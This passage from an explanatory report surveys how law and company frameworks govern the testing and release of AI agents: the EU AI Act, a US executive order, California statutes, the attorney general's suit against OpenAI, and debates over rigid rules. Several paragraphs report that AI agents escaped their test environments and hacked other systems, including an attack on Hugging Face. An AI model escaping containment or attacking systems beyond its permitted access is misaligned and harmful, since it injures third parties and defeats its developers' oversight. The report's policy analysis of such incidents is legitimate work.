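Validated deployment is the principle most directly about order, since it puts validation before an agent's release. The first stage, design, also fits the basics-first plan because it includes limited access, identities and logs. The last stage, operation, is easier to misread because it includes the emergency stop, which has to exist before the first run.

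Bengio and colleagues caution that some of the practices behind these principles are much more mature than others. Practices for teams of agents are still at the research stage, which is another reason to connect agents late. Bengio and colleagues also conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

Older government guidance also puts testing before release. The *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published in 2023 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies, advise developers to release a system only after an appropriate security evaluation. The AI Risk Management Framework, published the same year by NIST, the US standards institute, calls for organizations to determine whether development or deployment should go ahead. Both documents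 are voluntary and predate today's coding agents.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

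Developers that sign a code of practice agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a developer a recognized way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company meets the code. As with the company frameworks, the developer makes the first judgment about its own model, but here a regulator can challenge that judgment.

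It is less clear whether the Act covers tests like those in July. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this puts internal testing outside the Commission's authority, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The attack on Hugging Face had real victims, but an escape doesn't fit that definition well.

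The distinction matters because the model that drove most of the attack was never meant for release. If the law's duties began only at release, they would never have applied to it. But the duty to manage systemic risk would mean little if a developer could ignore every danger that arose before release. The Commission may soon have to take a position. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, over agents that had left their test environments and hacked other systems.

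In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly imposes no licensing requirement, but in the same month the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a de facto licensing system. Developers may therefore need government approval in practice without knowing in advance what they must show to get it.

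California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and to publish a report on each new frontier model before or at its release. The law mainly requires disclosure and lets developers choose which safeguards come first. But the state can penalize developers for not following their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal deployment.

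California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is also trying to apply much older law to internal testing. On 16 November he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

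California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the changes would include monitoring and secure test environments, and that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation. If Bonta wins, OpenAI would have a legal duty to put these safeguards in place before testing, without any new statute. The state's claims are still allegations, and OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified.

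### Too late or too rigid?

Critics who think the rules are too weak can point out that the lawsuit came four months after the attack, and that the EU investigations would come even later. Both may deter the next developer, but neither put a safeguard in place before July.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for legislation that acts earlier. He proposes requiring risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedding evaluators in companies, limiting how fast AI may improve itself, and controlling the pace of frontier development. He opposes stopping development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Calvin, however, criticizes Anthropic's own lobbying, objecting that a draft bill it shared with Congress would override parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block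 a dangerous system.

Others worry that a fixed sequence slows useful work without making it safer. Anthropic, for example, found that having to run a full set of capability tests every three months pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly, so it changed the interval to six months. It also stopped listing the exact controls that future models would need, because it found such lists too rigid. More flexible rules can adapt to new evidence, but they make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a company has broken them.

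Fixed sequences can also favour large firms, which can more easily afford safety cases, embedded evaluators and a 20% monitoring overhead. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting smaller developers. California, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Small companies exempt from rules about catastrophe still have reason to use a sandbox, because their agents can delete customers' data.

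Large developers that are careful may be at a disadvantage. OpenAI says its September pause hurt it competitively. It has since proposed common standards under which every developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model does. But OpenAI leaves open who would enforce the standards. It also wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies.

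A rule about order can be inexpensive and leave the choice of method open. For instance, a company could require a sandbox to pass a connection test before any agent runs code in it, but let each team choose its own sandbox.
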